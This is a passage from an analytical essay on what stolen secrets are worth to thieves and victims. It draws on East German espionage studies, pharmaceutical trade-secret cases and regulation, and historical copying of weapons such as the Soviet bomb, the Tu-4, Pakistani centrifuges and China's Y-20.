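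A small share of the stolen items seems to have produced most of the gain. Stasi evaluators graded many of the items and rated only 2.8 per cent of those very valuable. In the 2017 estimates, one very valuable item narrowed the gap about seventy times as much as the average item. Items of middling grade had no measurable effect, though low-grade items also appeared to help. Despite this irregularity, the results suggest that value density varies greatly within a single theft, and that a spy can do more damage by choosing the right file than by taking everything.

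Stolen secrets were also more portable when the recipient was already closer to the frontier. The effect per item was about twelve times larger in the quarter of cases where East Germany was closest to the West than in the quarter where it was furthest behind, where the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers near the frontier were better able to apply what they received. In electronics, the most heavily targeted sector, the West's lead grew from 376 per cent in 1972 to 416 per cent in 1989 despite the espionage. By the 2017 estimates, it would have reached 562 per cent without the espionage.

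The same equation allows a rough estimate of shelf life. The estimate of θ was 0.589, so if a sector's productivity moved closer to the West's than usual, about 59 per cent of that gain disappeared within three years, other things equal. Taken literally, a productivity gain from stolen information had a half-life of about two and a third years unless more information arrived. Errors in measuring productivity would produce some of this apparent fading, so the true half-life may well be longer. The equation also assumes that the stolen knowledge itself did not become obsolete, so it is poorly suited to estimating how long an individual secret stays useful.

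Espionage seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Sectors that received one more item of information per million euros of output later filed 0.115 fewer patent applications per million euros. An increase of one standard deviation in information received corresponds to a fall of about half the average East German patenting rate. West German patenting did not change. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, but the Stasi estimated that its work had saved the economy about 75 million marks in research spending. A country that cuts its research because it can steal the results has to keep stealing, and may become less able to understand what it steals.

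In *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, Hünermund and Hipp (2024) traced more than 25,000 East German inventors after 1990, when the country's enterprises closed or changed hands. They found that inventors in fields that espionage had supplied with Western knowledge were more likely to change employers and go on inventing in reunified Germany. So even if fewer inventions came out of those fields at the time, the people in them may have learned skills that lasted after the stolen documents lost their value.

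East Germany was also unusually well placed to gain from theft, because the state owned the factories and Western embargoes had closed off many legal ways of getting the same technology. The 16 sectors did not include finance, aerospace or the military, so the results apply directly to chemicals and electronics but not to trading strategies or weapons.

### What the victims lost

East German espionage had no measurable effect on West German productivity, probably because firms in the two countries hardly competed. Modern American companies do compete with the firms that receive their secrets. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) compiled 164 cases of economic espionage against American companies. China was the beneficiary in about four fifths of them. They compared publicly listed victims with other firms in the same industry before and after the espionage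 began. Relative to those firms, victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40 per cent within five years, and the losses persisted for up to a decade.

In 38 of the cases, the thief failed to deliver the secret. For example, a technical director at the paint maker Valspar downloaded its files, but the authorities arrested him before he could take them to his next employer in Shanghai. Firms in such cases suffered no significant loss, which supports the view that successful thefts caused the decline at the other firms. The evidence is stronger for revenue than for research spending, where the difference between successful and failed thefts was too uncertain to establish.

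Revenue losses were greatest in industries that spent relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli suggest this is because secrets become obsolete more slowly in those industries. One established secret may support a firm's position for many years when technology changes slowly, so losing it is serious, whereas a secret in a fast-moving industry would soon have lost its value anyway. This fits the idea that owners lose most from the theft of secrets with a long shelf life.

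American exports in the sectors targeted for theft fell by 60 per cent over ten years. Surprisingly, Chinese exports in the same sectors made no net gain, falling at first and then recovering. The stolen secrets may have had low portability, so that Chinese firms could not make full use of them. The firms may also have sold the resulting products at home, where they would not appear in export statistics.

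Both the 40 per cent and the 60 per cent look too large to be the effect of one stolen secret. More than half of the victims were among the three largest listed firms in their industry, and the Chinese government may have subsidised competitors in the sectors its spies targeted. The failed thefts partly address this concern, but only about 27 of them involved listed firms. The sample also contains only cases that somebody detected and reported, so it would miss a thief who quietly uses a process for twenty years, and such thefts may be the most profitable.

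### From an industry average to a single secret

These studies offer only limited guidance on what a particular file is worth to a thief. Levin and colleagues asked managers about typical innovations in their industry, whereas thieves presumably prefer exceptional ones. Managers also used the seven-point scale differently, so one person's five may have been another's three. Industry is a better guide to how long copying takes than to how much it costs. Estimates of the cost of duplication varied so much within industries that the differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, while the differences in the time required were significant for nearly every category.

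Even for time, the average is a poor guide to any one product. For about half of the 48 products that Mansfield and his colleagues studied, copying took either less than 40 per cent of the original development time or longer than the original development. After a ten-year project, a company using the 70 per cent average would expect a rival to catch up in seven years, but it might take the rival fewer than four or more than ten.

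## Regulatory and court records on stolen drug data and processes

Companies that copy drugs spend much of their time satisfying regulators. Stolen files shorten only part of that work, and how much depends on what the thief took.

### Four things a thief can take

Once a drug is on sale, its molecular structure is hardly worth stealing, because the patent has already disclosed it. A structure stolen before the owner applies for a patent is worth more, since a rival could start work on similar molecules or even file first. The rival would still have to run all the human trials, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter them never reach the market.

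Trial data cost far more to produce, but a thief cannot easily submit stolen data as their own. An application has to identify the doctors and hospitals that ran each trial, and inspectors can visit them and compare the submitted results with patients' records. The data also describe a product made in the owner's plant rather than the thief's.

The work left after someone steals a manufacturing process depends on the kind of drug. For a simple chemical, a company with a suitable plant mainly has to show that its tablets put the same amount of the same ingredient into the blood. Biological drugs, which companies grow in living cells, are harder to copy because a small change in temperature or nutrients can alter the product, so regulators want much more evidence that a copy matches the original.

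A thief can also take the cells themselves. The thief has to keep a stolen cell line or bacterial strain alive, but it multiplies, so one vial can supply a factory indefinitely. The thief still needs a manufacturing process, a plant and regulatory approval. Regulators ask where the cells came from, so the thief has to invent a history, which a DNA test may expose as false.

### From a stolen process to an approved copy

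Industry estimates for developing a biosimilar, an approved copy of a biological drug, typically range from six to nine years and from $100 million to $300 million. The seven-year delay assumed for the drug process in the present-value model falls within that range.

The work starts with process development. Engineers create cells that produce the right protein, then adjust how they grow the cells and purify the product until it resembles the original. Stolen documents help most at this stage because they contain settings that a competitor would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

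The company then compares its own batches with the original drug, which it can buy. It tests the protein's structure, purity and effect on cells. Stolen test methods could save some time, but the thief still has to make consistent batches and cannot use results from the owner's batches in place of tests on its own.

Human trials come next, and stolen documents save almost none of the time or money they require. A pharmacokinetic study measures how much of the drug reaches the blood and how quickly the body clears it. Traditionally, a comparative efficacy study follows, in which some patients receive the copy and others the original. According to Goodwin's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development* (2026), efficacy studies can take one to three years and cost about $24 million. The FDA estimates that simplifying pharmacokinetic studies would cut their cost by up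 to half, or about $20 million per drug, which implies a current cost of around $40 million.

Finally, the regulator inspects the plant and reviews the application. The FDA aims to finish a standard biosimilar review in about a year, but a bad inspection can delay approval. In 2023 it declined to approve Alvotech's copy of the arthritis drug Humira because of problems at the company's Reykjavik plant, and it did not approve the copy until February 2024. That case involved no theft, but a thief with perfect documents could fail an inspection in the same way.

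### Approval with fewer trials

In October 2025 the FDA published draft guidance under which many biosimilars would no longer need a comparative efficacy study. The agency reasoned that laboratory analysis can now detect differences between two proteins that a trial in patients would miss. According to RAPS's *FDA proposes to cut comparative efficacy study requirements*, the exceptions include drugs for which a pharmacokinetic study is not feasible or clinically relevant. A drug injected into the eye, for example, barely reaches the blood.

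Estimates of the savings vary widely. FDA Law Blog's *PK Studies in the Crosshairs* (2026) gives the FDA's figures as up to $150 million and about two to four years. The $150 million maximum is six times the $24 million cost of a typical study, so most companies would presumably save much less. But saving even two years would matter to a thief. In the present-value model, cutting the delay from seven years to five raises the value of the drug process from 246 to 329, before the cost of complementary assets.

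FDA commissioner Marty Makary said that final guidance would follow within three to six months (Bloomberg Government, *FDA to Speed Biosimilar Approvals in Push to Cut Drug Costs*, 2025), but it took longer. Biosimilar makers wanted the FDA to make laboratory comparison the default, while the trade group for the original drugs' makers disagreed (Eglovitch, *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars*, 2026). In March 2026 the FDA also proposed simpler pharmacokinetic studies and, according to RAPS's *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study*, withdrew its 2015 guidance on demonstrating similarity. The new recommendations were still drafts in late August (Schoenthaler, *FAQ*, 2026).

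In November 2026 the Indian company Biocon (2026) announced European authorisation for its copy of the breast cancer drug pertuzumab. It was the first biosimilar to go through the European regulator's new route, which accepts analytical and pharmacokinetic data in place of a comparative efficacy trial. The FDA approved the same copy that month, but under a settlement with Genentech, which makes the original, the earliest licensed launch in the United States is in 2028, according to Business Standard's *Biocon secures USFDA approval for Pebrilzo, its fifth cancer biosimilar* (2026). Even a company that copies a drug legally may therefore have to wait more than a year after approval to sell it there.

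The barrier also differs between countries. Pearce IP lists two pertuzumab copies that India approved in 2024, one on condition that its maker submit further studies. The FDA did not approve a copy until November 2025. A thief willing to start in India or another large market may be able to sell well before American approval would allow. But easier approval also helps honest competitors, so the thief would probably face more rivals and lower prices.

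### Medytox's process on sale in America

Botulinum toxin, best known as Allergan's Botox, relaxes muscles and smooths wrinkles. In 2019 Allergan and the South Korean company Medytox filed a complaint with the US International Trade Commission, which can ban imports made with stolen secrets. They accused another Korean company, Daewoong, of using Medytox's bacterial strain and manufacturing process to make a rival product, which the American company Evolus was selling in the United States as Jeuveau.

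The main evidence about the strain was genetic. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Commission Opinion* (2021), the judge found that the two companies' bacteria shared six distinctive variations in a genome of nearly 3.7 million letters. The judge concluded that Daewoong's strain had come from Medytox, although nobody could show when or how a sample had left the company. Daewoong had claimed that it found its bacteria in soil, but dropped that defence when the Commission reviewed the case.

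The Commission nevertheless decided that the strain was not a trade secret. Scientists had shared its parent strain freely for decades. One of them took a sample from the University of Wisconsin to Korea in the late 1970s and later gave it to Medytox without conditions. The Commission agreed with the judge, however, that Daewoong had misappropriated Medytox's manufacturing process. Medytox had recorded its improvements to that process in batch records and quality plans, which a thief can copy.

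A strain can be useful to a thief even if it is not legally a secret. The genome of a closely related strain was public, but Medytox and Allergan argued that nobody could create living bacteria from a published sequence. The Commission's staff lawyers added that Daewoong could not find a company that would license it a suitable strain. But Daewoong reported in 2020 that it had obtained a strain from another source, and Cho, in *Botox Companies Breathe a Sigh of Relief After ITC Final Ruling*, wrote that about 20 Korean companies and institutions had botulinum strains. A living sample may have been much harder to get in 2010 than in 2020.

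The judge had recommended banning the imports for ten years, but the U.S. International Trade Commission (2020) set the ban at 21 months. It normally bases the length of such a ban on how long the secret would have taken to develop independently, and it considered only the process because it had excluded the strain. The 21 months can therefore probably be read as a rough official estimate of the head start that the process gave Daewoong.

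This head start is worth much less than the process itself. In the present-value model, the process is worth 246 to a thief who starts selling after seven years. It is worth 190 to a company that develops the same process honestly and starts selling 21 months later. The theft therefore gains the thief 56, less than a quarter of the value of the process.

Daewoong was looking for a strain in 2009 and 2010. It launched its product in Korea in 2014, and Evolus began selling it in the United States in 2019, so the time to use was about four years in Korea and nine in the United States. Medytox was even slower to reach the American market. It used the same strain and process to make a product for that market and licensed it to Allergan, but the product still had no FDA approval when the Commission ruled. An established drug company with factories and a sales partner can evidently use secrets like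 these.

The ban hardly took effect. In February 2021 Evolus agreed to pay $35 million and royalties in a settlement, and it kept selling Jeuveau. The Commission withdrew its orders and later vacated its decision. In 2023, however, a court in Seoul ordered Daewoong to hand over the strain and pay 40 billion won. Daewoong appealed.

### Genentech's documents in a new factory

Racho Jordanov and Rose Lin co-founded JHL Biotech in Taiwan in 2012, with no established drug business to build on. Both later pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets from Genentech. The secrets concerned the cystic fibrosis drug Pulmozyme and the cancer drugs Rituxan, Herceptin and Avastin, according to Goodwin's *JHL Biotech Co-Founders Convicted in Genentech Trade Secret Theft* (2021).

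Jordanov used Genentech's technology transfer documents to develop, build and run JHL's new facilities, according to Goodwin's *JHL Biotech Co-Founders Sentenced to Jail for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2022). Companies write such documents to enable a plant to make a drug for the first time, so they are probably as portable as a written process can be. JHL also hired former Genentech employees, who could supply some of the tacit knowledge the documents lacked.

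A drug plant also needs written procedures for everything from cleaning equipment to releasing a batch. According to the indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CEO And COO Of JHL Biotech Charged With Conspiracy*, JHL's employees drafted about 90 of these from Genentech documents, sometimes replacing Genentech's logo with JHL's. Prosecutors said this saved JHL thousands of dollars, which is very little compared with the cost of a biosimilar. The time saved may have mattered more, but prosecutors did not estimate it.

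JHL still had to obtain suitable cells, show that its own batches matched the originals, run trials and pass inspections. It never brought a copy of any of the four drugs to market. After the scandal it changed its name to Eden Biologics, and BioSpace's *JHL's Judas Kiss* reported that the company had one drug in trials, for osteoporosis. This doesn't prove the documents were inadequate, because Genentech sued in 2018, before JHL could have completed the usual six to nine years of development.

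JHL nevertheless made money from the theft before it had a drug to sell. In December 2016 the French company Sanofi paid it $101 million as part of a partnership to sell biosimilars in China. Jordanov and Lin admitted defrauding Sanofi by misrepresenting where JHL's data had come from. This was one way to avoid Arrow's paradox, because they had to show Sanofi only a company that appeared to have developed good processes, not the secrets themselves. A thief who can attract investors may therefore benefit from a stolen drug process years before any regulator approves the product.

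### Copying a vaccine without a theft

A project in South Africa gives some idea of how far a competent team can get without stolen files. In June 2021 the World Health Organization chose a group that included the Cape Town company Afrigen to develop mRNA vaccines for poorer countries. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body uses to make a harmless piece of a virus. Moderna and Pfizer, which sold the leading mRNA Covid vaccines, did not agree to share their processes.

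South Africa's Afrigen decided to reproduce Moderna's vaccine from public information. Scientists at Stanford University had already worked out the vaccine's genetic sequence from drops left in used vials, and Moderna had promised not to enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic. Afrigen's team began work in the autumn of 2021 and announced in early February 2022 that it had made the vaccine in the laboratory.

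Making it on a larger scale was harder. The team had to learn to enclose the mRNA reliably in tiny particles of fat, obtain specialised equipment and ingredients, and produce material clean enough to inject into people. Afrigen hoped to start human trials in November 2022 but missed that date. Demand for Covid vaccines was falling by then, and the project increasingly turned to other diseases.

WHO officials estimated that help from an experienced manufacturer would have saved at least a year. A stolen process file alone would presumably have saved less, because it would not have come with engineers who could answer questions. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. It could move that fast because it already had a process, a plant and people who had made similar products.

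The comparison is limited because Afrigen was building a new facility, training staff from other countries, and working openly with advice from outside scientists. A large vaccine company might have finished sooner with the same public information, and a thief working in secret might have taken longer.

### Making money from trial data alone

Trial results can be very valuable to someone who does not intend to make the drug. In July 2008 Sidney Gilman, a neurologist who was helping monitor a trial of the Alzheimer's drug bapineuzumab, gave its unpublished results to Mathew Martoma of the hedge fund SAC Capital. The results were disappointing, and the fund sold its shares in the drug's two developers and bet against both companies before they announced the results less than two weeks later. Prosecutors put the fund's profits and avoided losses at about $275 million, and a jury convicted Martoma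 in 2014.

The trial results could be used within days, and trading on them required only capital and a brokerage account. Their shelf life was just as short, because they were worthless for trading once the companies had published them. In these respects trial results are much more like a trading strategy than a drug process. Hackers have sought such information too. In 2014 the security firm FireEye described a group that had broken into the email of more than 100 companies, mostly in health care, apparently to trade on what it read.

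A rival drug company can use the data to avoid trials that are likely to fail. Suppose it is about to spend $200 million on a trial of a similar drug that would be worth $500 million if it worked. If the company thinks the chance of success is 50 per cent, it expects to gain $50 million on average. Stolen data from someone else's failed trial then leads it to lower its estimate to 10 per cent. Going ahead would now lose $150 million on average, so the company cancels the trial and benefits from the theft without making or selling anything.

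A company can also draw the wrong conclusion from a failed trial. Bapineuzumab, which targeted amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, failed again in larger trials in 2012. But lecanemab, which also targets amyloid, won full FDA approval in 2023. A company that abandoned amyloid after seeing the bapineuzumab data would have missed that opportunity. Detailed data could have been more useful than the headline result, because they might have suggested a better dose or more suitable patients.

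American law requires companies to publish summary results of many trials, often within about a year of finishing them, although they can delay this for drugs not yet approved. The bare fact that a drug failed therefore tends to have a short shelf life as a secret. Records of individual patients and abandoned laboratory experiments may stay private much longer, and a rival could keep learning from them.

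### Thefts that never reach court

Court records cover only the thefts that owners discover and think worth pursuing. The Trade Commission deals with imports, so Daewoong could have avoided its ban by staying out of the American market. The bacteria also gave Medytox unusually good evidence. A stolen chemical process may leave no comparable trace in the finished drug, and the chemical firms in Mansfield's study considered illegal copying of processes hard to detect.

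Theft of trial data probably appears in court records even less often than theft of processes. If a company cancels a project because of what it learned from stolen results, the owner of the data has no product to examine, and outsiders will assume the company changed its mind. Insider trading is easier to detect because regulators can look for people who traded just before an announcement.

The records also leave out thieves who never sought approval. Approval is needed only for legal sale, and some people sell unlicensed botulinum toxin and counterfeit cancer drugs without it. Other companies stole a process, could not make it work and gave up. Their victims probably never found out, so court cases may make stolen processes seem more usable than they are. Court cases also miss most of the gains from stolen data.

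## Historical cases of states copying stolen weapon designs

A government can use a copied weapon without a regulator's approval, but it still has to make the weapon work, and its rival can improve the original in the meantime. The table compares four attempts. In the last one, nobody has proved that the stolen files were used to design the aircraft.

| Case | What the state obtained | What it had to provide | How long it took | The rival's position by then |
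|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | A detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, 1945 | Uranium mines, reactors, plutonium plants | 4 years to the first test | About 170 bombs and better designs |
| Soviet Tu-4 bomber | Three B-29 aircraft, 1944 | Engines, materials, electronics, production lines | 2 years from Stalin's order to the first flight | A larger bomber flying and a jet bomber nearly ready |
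| Pakistani centrifuges | Designs, suppliers' names and an engineer who knew the machines, 1975 | Workshops, an enrichment plant, a purchasing network | Over 2 years to the first enrichment, under 10 to bomb-grade uranium | More productive centrifuges |
| Chinese Y-20 transport | Files on the C-17, 2010 | An aircraft industry, with Russian engines at first | 3 years to the first flight, 6 to service | Still relying on the C-17 |

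### The Soviet atomic bomb

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The bomb worked by implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it sustains a chain reaction. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949.

Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the Soviet Union still needed an entire nuclear industry to use the stolen bomb plans. Building it took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the original bomb. Progress depended mainly on the supply of uranium, because the Soviet Union had hardly any working uranium mines in 1945. That year its physicists found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in occupied Germany, which the project's leader,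 Igor Kurchatov, reportedly said had saved a year. The first reactor for making bomb plutonium needed about 150 tonnes of uranium and did not start until June 1948.

A stolen design saves little time when another part of the project takes longer than the remaining design work. Suppose that, without espionage, designing an atomic bomb would take six years and making the plutonium four. If both jobs start together, the bomb is ready after six years. If stolen plans cut the design work to one year, the plutonium still takes four, so the bomb is ready only two years sooner despite five fewer years of design work.

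The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design in September 1951, two years after it tested its copy of the American bomb, which fits his estimate. But the spies also supplied information about reactors and plutonium, so they may have shortened the slower work of producing plutonium too.

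After the war, Britain had Fuchs himself and other scientists back from Los Alamos, but it did not test a bomb until October 1952. It decided to build one only in 1947 and had less money to spend than the Soviet Union. Its better access to the knowledge evidently didn't make up for a later start and a smaller programme.

By the time of the Soviet test, the United States had already tested better designs. This hardly reduced the value of the stolen one, since a bomb of the 1945 type could still destroy a city.

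### The Tu-4, copied from the aircraft itself

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after attacking Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, used another for test flights and kept the third for reference.

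The aircraft gave them information that drawings might have lacked. They could weigh every part, see how the parts fitted together and measure the bomber's performance in the air. But a finished part shows only one measurement, whereas a drawing usually gives the range within which the part will still work. The part also comes without instructions for casting it or treating the metal.

Soviet engineers copying the B-29 had trouble even with the thickness of its aluminium skin, because American sheet was measured in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills rolled metric sheet. If a mill offered only 1.5 and 2 millimetre sheet in place of one sixteenth of an inch, the first would be 6 per cent too thin and the second 26 per cent too heavy. The engineers had to recalculate thicknesses throughout the aircraft, but the finished copy, the Tu-4, weighed only about 1 per cent more than the B-29. They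 used Soviet engines and guns, and many of their suppliers had to learn to make unfamiliar materials and instruments.

The Tu-4 first flew in May 1947, just under two years after Stalin ordered it. Boeing had also taken about two years to get the B-29 from prototype order to first flight, so copying the bomber was hardly faster than developing the original. But Soviet industry started much further behind and would presumably have needed longer to develop a comparable bomber by itself.

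By then the United States had flown the much larger B-36, and its B-47 jet bomber first flew in December 1947. In 1951, heavy losses to Soviet-built jet fighters ended daylight B-29 raids over Korea, and the Tu-4 would have been just as vulnerable. Its usefulness depended on escaping enemy fighters, so it became obsolete much faster than the bomb it carried.

### URENCO's centrifuges in Pakistan

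The metallurgist A.Q. Khan worked in the 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm that served URENCO, the uranium enrichment company of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. In 1974 he helped translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

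Khan brought knowledge as well as documents, because he had spent over three years among people who worked on the machines. The suppliers' names may have been just as useful. With a few pages of names, Pakistan knew where to buy special steel, valves and power supplies, so it could get many of the complementary assets abroad instead of learning to make them. Few secrets in this comparison are likely to have had a higher value density.

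Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978 and produced bomb-grade material in the first half of the 1980s. Dennis cites news reports that China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint in 1982, with enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. He thinks this gift did little to speed up the programme, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn how to build the device. That is hard to establish without knowing how long they would have taken without it.

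URENCO meanwhile developed much more productive centrifuges. Pakistan could make up much of the difference by running more of the older machines, but a company selling enrichment at market prices could not afford to. Khan's network later supplied the older design to Iran, whose engineers had the trouble with sweat and gloves that Carrigan described. Iran was still running machines of this type in the 2020s, nearly fifty years after Khan left the Netherlands.

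### The C-17 files and China's Y-20

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, had a small company that dealt in aircraft equipment. From 2008 to 2014 he helped two hackers in China steal data from American defence contractors, including files on Boeing's C-17 military transport.

In their own report, as summarised by Softpedia, the hackers claimed to have taken 630,000 files in 85,000 folders, totalling 65 gigabytes, and put the C-17's research and development cost at $3.4 billion. Washington Free Beacon's *China Hacked F-22, F-35 Stealth Jet Secrets* gave the operation's cost as the equivalent of more than $500,000, while Paganini (2014), in *Chinese Executive charged of hacking on Boeing and other defense contractors*, reported about $1 million for a team and infrastructure outside China.

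If the files were worth what the aircraft cost to develop, their value density would be:

$3.4 billion ÷ 65,000 megabytes = about $52,000 per megabyte

The C-17 files had about 80 times the value density of the AI model in the earlier example, but the chemical process in that example had nearly 4,000 times the value density of the C-17 files. The C-17's development cost was 3,400 to 6,800 times the reported cost of the theft.

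These ratios are a poor guide to the thieves' profit because they use the development cost to Boeing and the US government rather than the value of the files to China. If the files saved China a tenth of that cost, they would be worth $340 million, or about $5,200 per megabyte. The hackers also wanted to impress whoever was paying them, and Paganini quotes an FBI agent warning that they might have exaggerated their success.

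According to an FBI affidavit reproduced in the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Application for a Search Warrant* (2017), a Boeing employee told the FBI that the C-17 had about 112,910 unique parts and roughly six documents for each, which comes to some 677,000 documents. The hackers' 630,000 files would be 93 per cent of that number, but nobody has shown that they were the same documents. Boeing kept the information on how the parts connect in a separate database, so a thief with only the part files would know how to make each piece but not how to assemble the aircraft.

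Su's expertise made the theft more selective. Defense One's *US arrests Chinese aerospace exec in hacking conspiracy* (2014) reported that the hackers sent him a 1,467-page directory of 50,000 files. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, he marked the useful files and folders in yellow and later translated some of the stolen material into Chinese.

Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) quoted emails in which Su wrote that the information was not easy to sell and that charging for a sample would make it harder to collect the "big money" later. He also complained that "they" were "too stingy". He didn't say who "they" were, but he may well have meant potential buyers. His difficulty resembles Arrow's paradox.

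Su admitted in his guilty plea that he and the hackers stole military data and sent it out of the United States. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Computer Systems* adds that the hackers were Chinese military officers and that the group addressed reports to the Chinese army's general staff. Su received a 46-month sentence.

How China used the data is much less certain. In *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, a history from the US Air Force's investigators, Kidwell claims that the files let China reverse engineer many aircraft components and save time and money, but she doesn't name any of the components. The facts in Su's plea agreement do not mention the Y-20, a Chinese transport that resembles the C-17.

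In the affidavit, the FBI agent argued that China could not have developed the Y-20 so quickly without vast amounts of detailed design data. But China had started its large-transport programme by 2007, about three years before the theft, and the Y-20 first flew in January 2013. A magazine article that the agent cited suggested that the Y-20's design was based on the Il-76, a Russian transport that China already owned. China may have used the stolen files to improve parts of the aircraft, but it is very unlikely to have started the design from them.

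The first Y-20s also used Russian engines. Boeing bought the C-17's engines from Pratt & Whitney, so Boeing's files would probably not have taught China how to make them. The theft still shows how long a weapon secret can stay useful. The C-17 had been in service for about fifteen years when the hackers took the data, and the United States had no replacement for it when the Y-20 entered service in 2016.

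### How much the documents leave out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), based partly on interviews with weapon designers, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing a bomb depends on judgement learned by working with experienced designers. If every country stopped designing nuclear weapons, this judgement could die out within a generation or so. The weapons would then be partly "uninvented", because a new programme would have to relearn much of the work even if it had the old documents.

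The first bomb designers themselves underestimated the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

Dennis adds that American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapon designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 people at that level. When it opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, the new designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device.

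The Livermore case is limited evidence about how hard copying is, because its designers were trying new materials and techniques. Closely copying a proven design is easier. The first nuclear tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all succeeded.

The main criticism of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is that a crude bomb needs much less of this judgement than a compact, reliable warhead. In an experiment that began in 1964, Livermore asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and within three years they had produced a plausible implosion design. They did not have to make the plutonium or build the device, so the experiment did not test the workshop skills a real programme needs.

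Tacit knowledge can also become less important as equipment improves. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. Laboratories once relied on a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now they buy a machine. A weapon design that was hard to use when it was stolen may therefore become more portable as machine tools and software take over some of the skilled work.

Tacit knowledge still affects how long a programme takes. Dennis concludes that lacking it probably won't stop a secret nuclear programme, but will make early failures more likely and raise the cost. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

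### Has complexity made copying harder?

Gilli and Gilli argue that stolen designs were far more useful a century ago than they are now. Copying saves time only if the copier can easily acquire the industry it needs and the inventor's know-how spreads easily. Both conditions held for battleships. Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service by October 1909.

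Aircraft have since become much more complicated. According to Gilli and Gilli, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of code, compared with 1.7 million for the F-22 and 5.6 million for the F-35.

The number of possible conflicts between components grows faster than the number of components. With n components there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 300 components make about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 make about 45 billion. Most of these pairs never affect each other, but engineers still have to find the ones that do.

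For *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority*, Gady (2019) interviewed Andrea and Mauro Gilli about what a stolen design might lack. Mauro Gilli said it might be out of date, hard to understand or missing instructions for producing a material. Even a perfect component may corrode because of the metal next to it, and small errors in cooling holes can ruin an engine. He said China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, but its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

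Hackers may be able to steal some of this experience. James Lewis, a technology and security analyst, told a US congressional commission that contractors' databases record design changes, test results and how engineers overcame production problems (Lewis, 2014, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*). He thought that without espionage, China would probably have needed years longer to produce a stealth fighter.

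Lewis also stressed what China had learned legally. Foreign aircraft companies taught Chinese workers to meet Western standards, and Russia licensed China to assemble 200 Su-27 fighters from kits. Halfway through the order, China revealed the J-11, which looked exactly like the Su-27. Like the East German industries that gained most from espionage, Chinese factories became better able to use stolen designs as they approached the technological frontier.

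Gilli and Gilli's article prompted several replies, including a debate in the same journal, *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). Horowitz had earlier warned that military technology might become easier to loot as it drew more on commercial products. Gilli and Gilli respond that a state that buys advanced components must still make them work together. That answer is more convincing for a stealth fighter than for a small drone, which a state can assemble largely from commercial parts.

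In *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (The Diplomat, 2019), the political scientist Robert Farley took the argument seriously because it implied that the leading military power could keep its lead much longer than most theories assumed. But he objected that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of every other country.

In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, Gilli and Gilli replied that second-best technology may be worth little, since a few loose fasteners can make a stealth aircraft visible to a good radar. They also noted that no other country had matched American stealth aircraft thirty years after the first one entered service, even though a Soviet physicist had published the theory of radar reflection in 1962 and China and Russia had examined the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that Serbia shot down in 1999.

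Their reply makes sense for a war against the United States, but the second-best stealth aircraft could still be decisive against a neighbour with older radars and fighters. The comparison with the F-22 also assumes that China wanted an equivalent aircraft, but the larger J-20 may reflect different priorities, such as range.

China has made considerable progress since 2019. The Washington Times (2022) reported that China had displayed J-20s with engines that Chinese state media described as domestically made. By most estimates, China had about 300 J-20s by 2025, more than the total number of F-22s the United States built. That September, it showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, taking off from an aircraft carrier. Two new tailless combat aircraft had appeared over China in December 2024, three months before the United States chose Boeing to build its next fighter.

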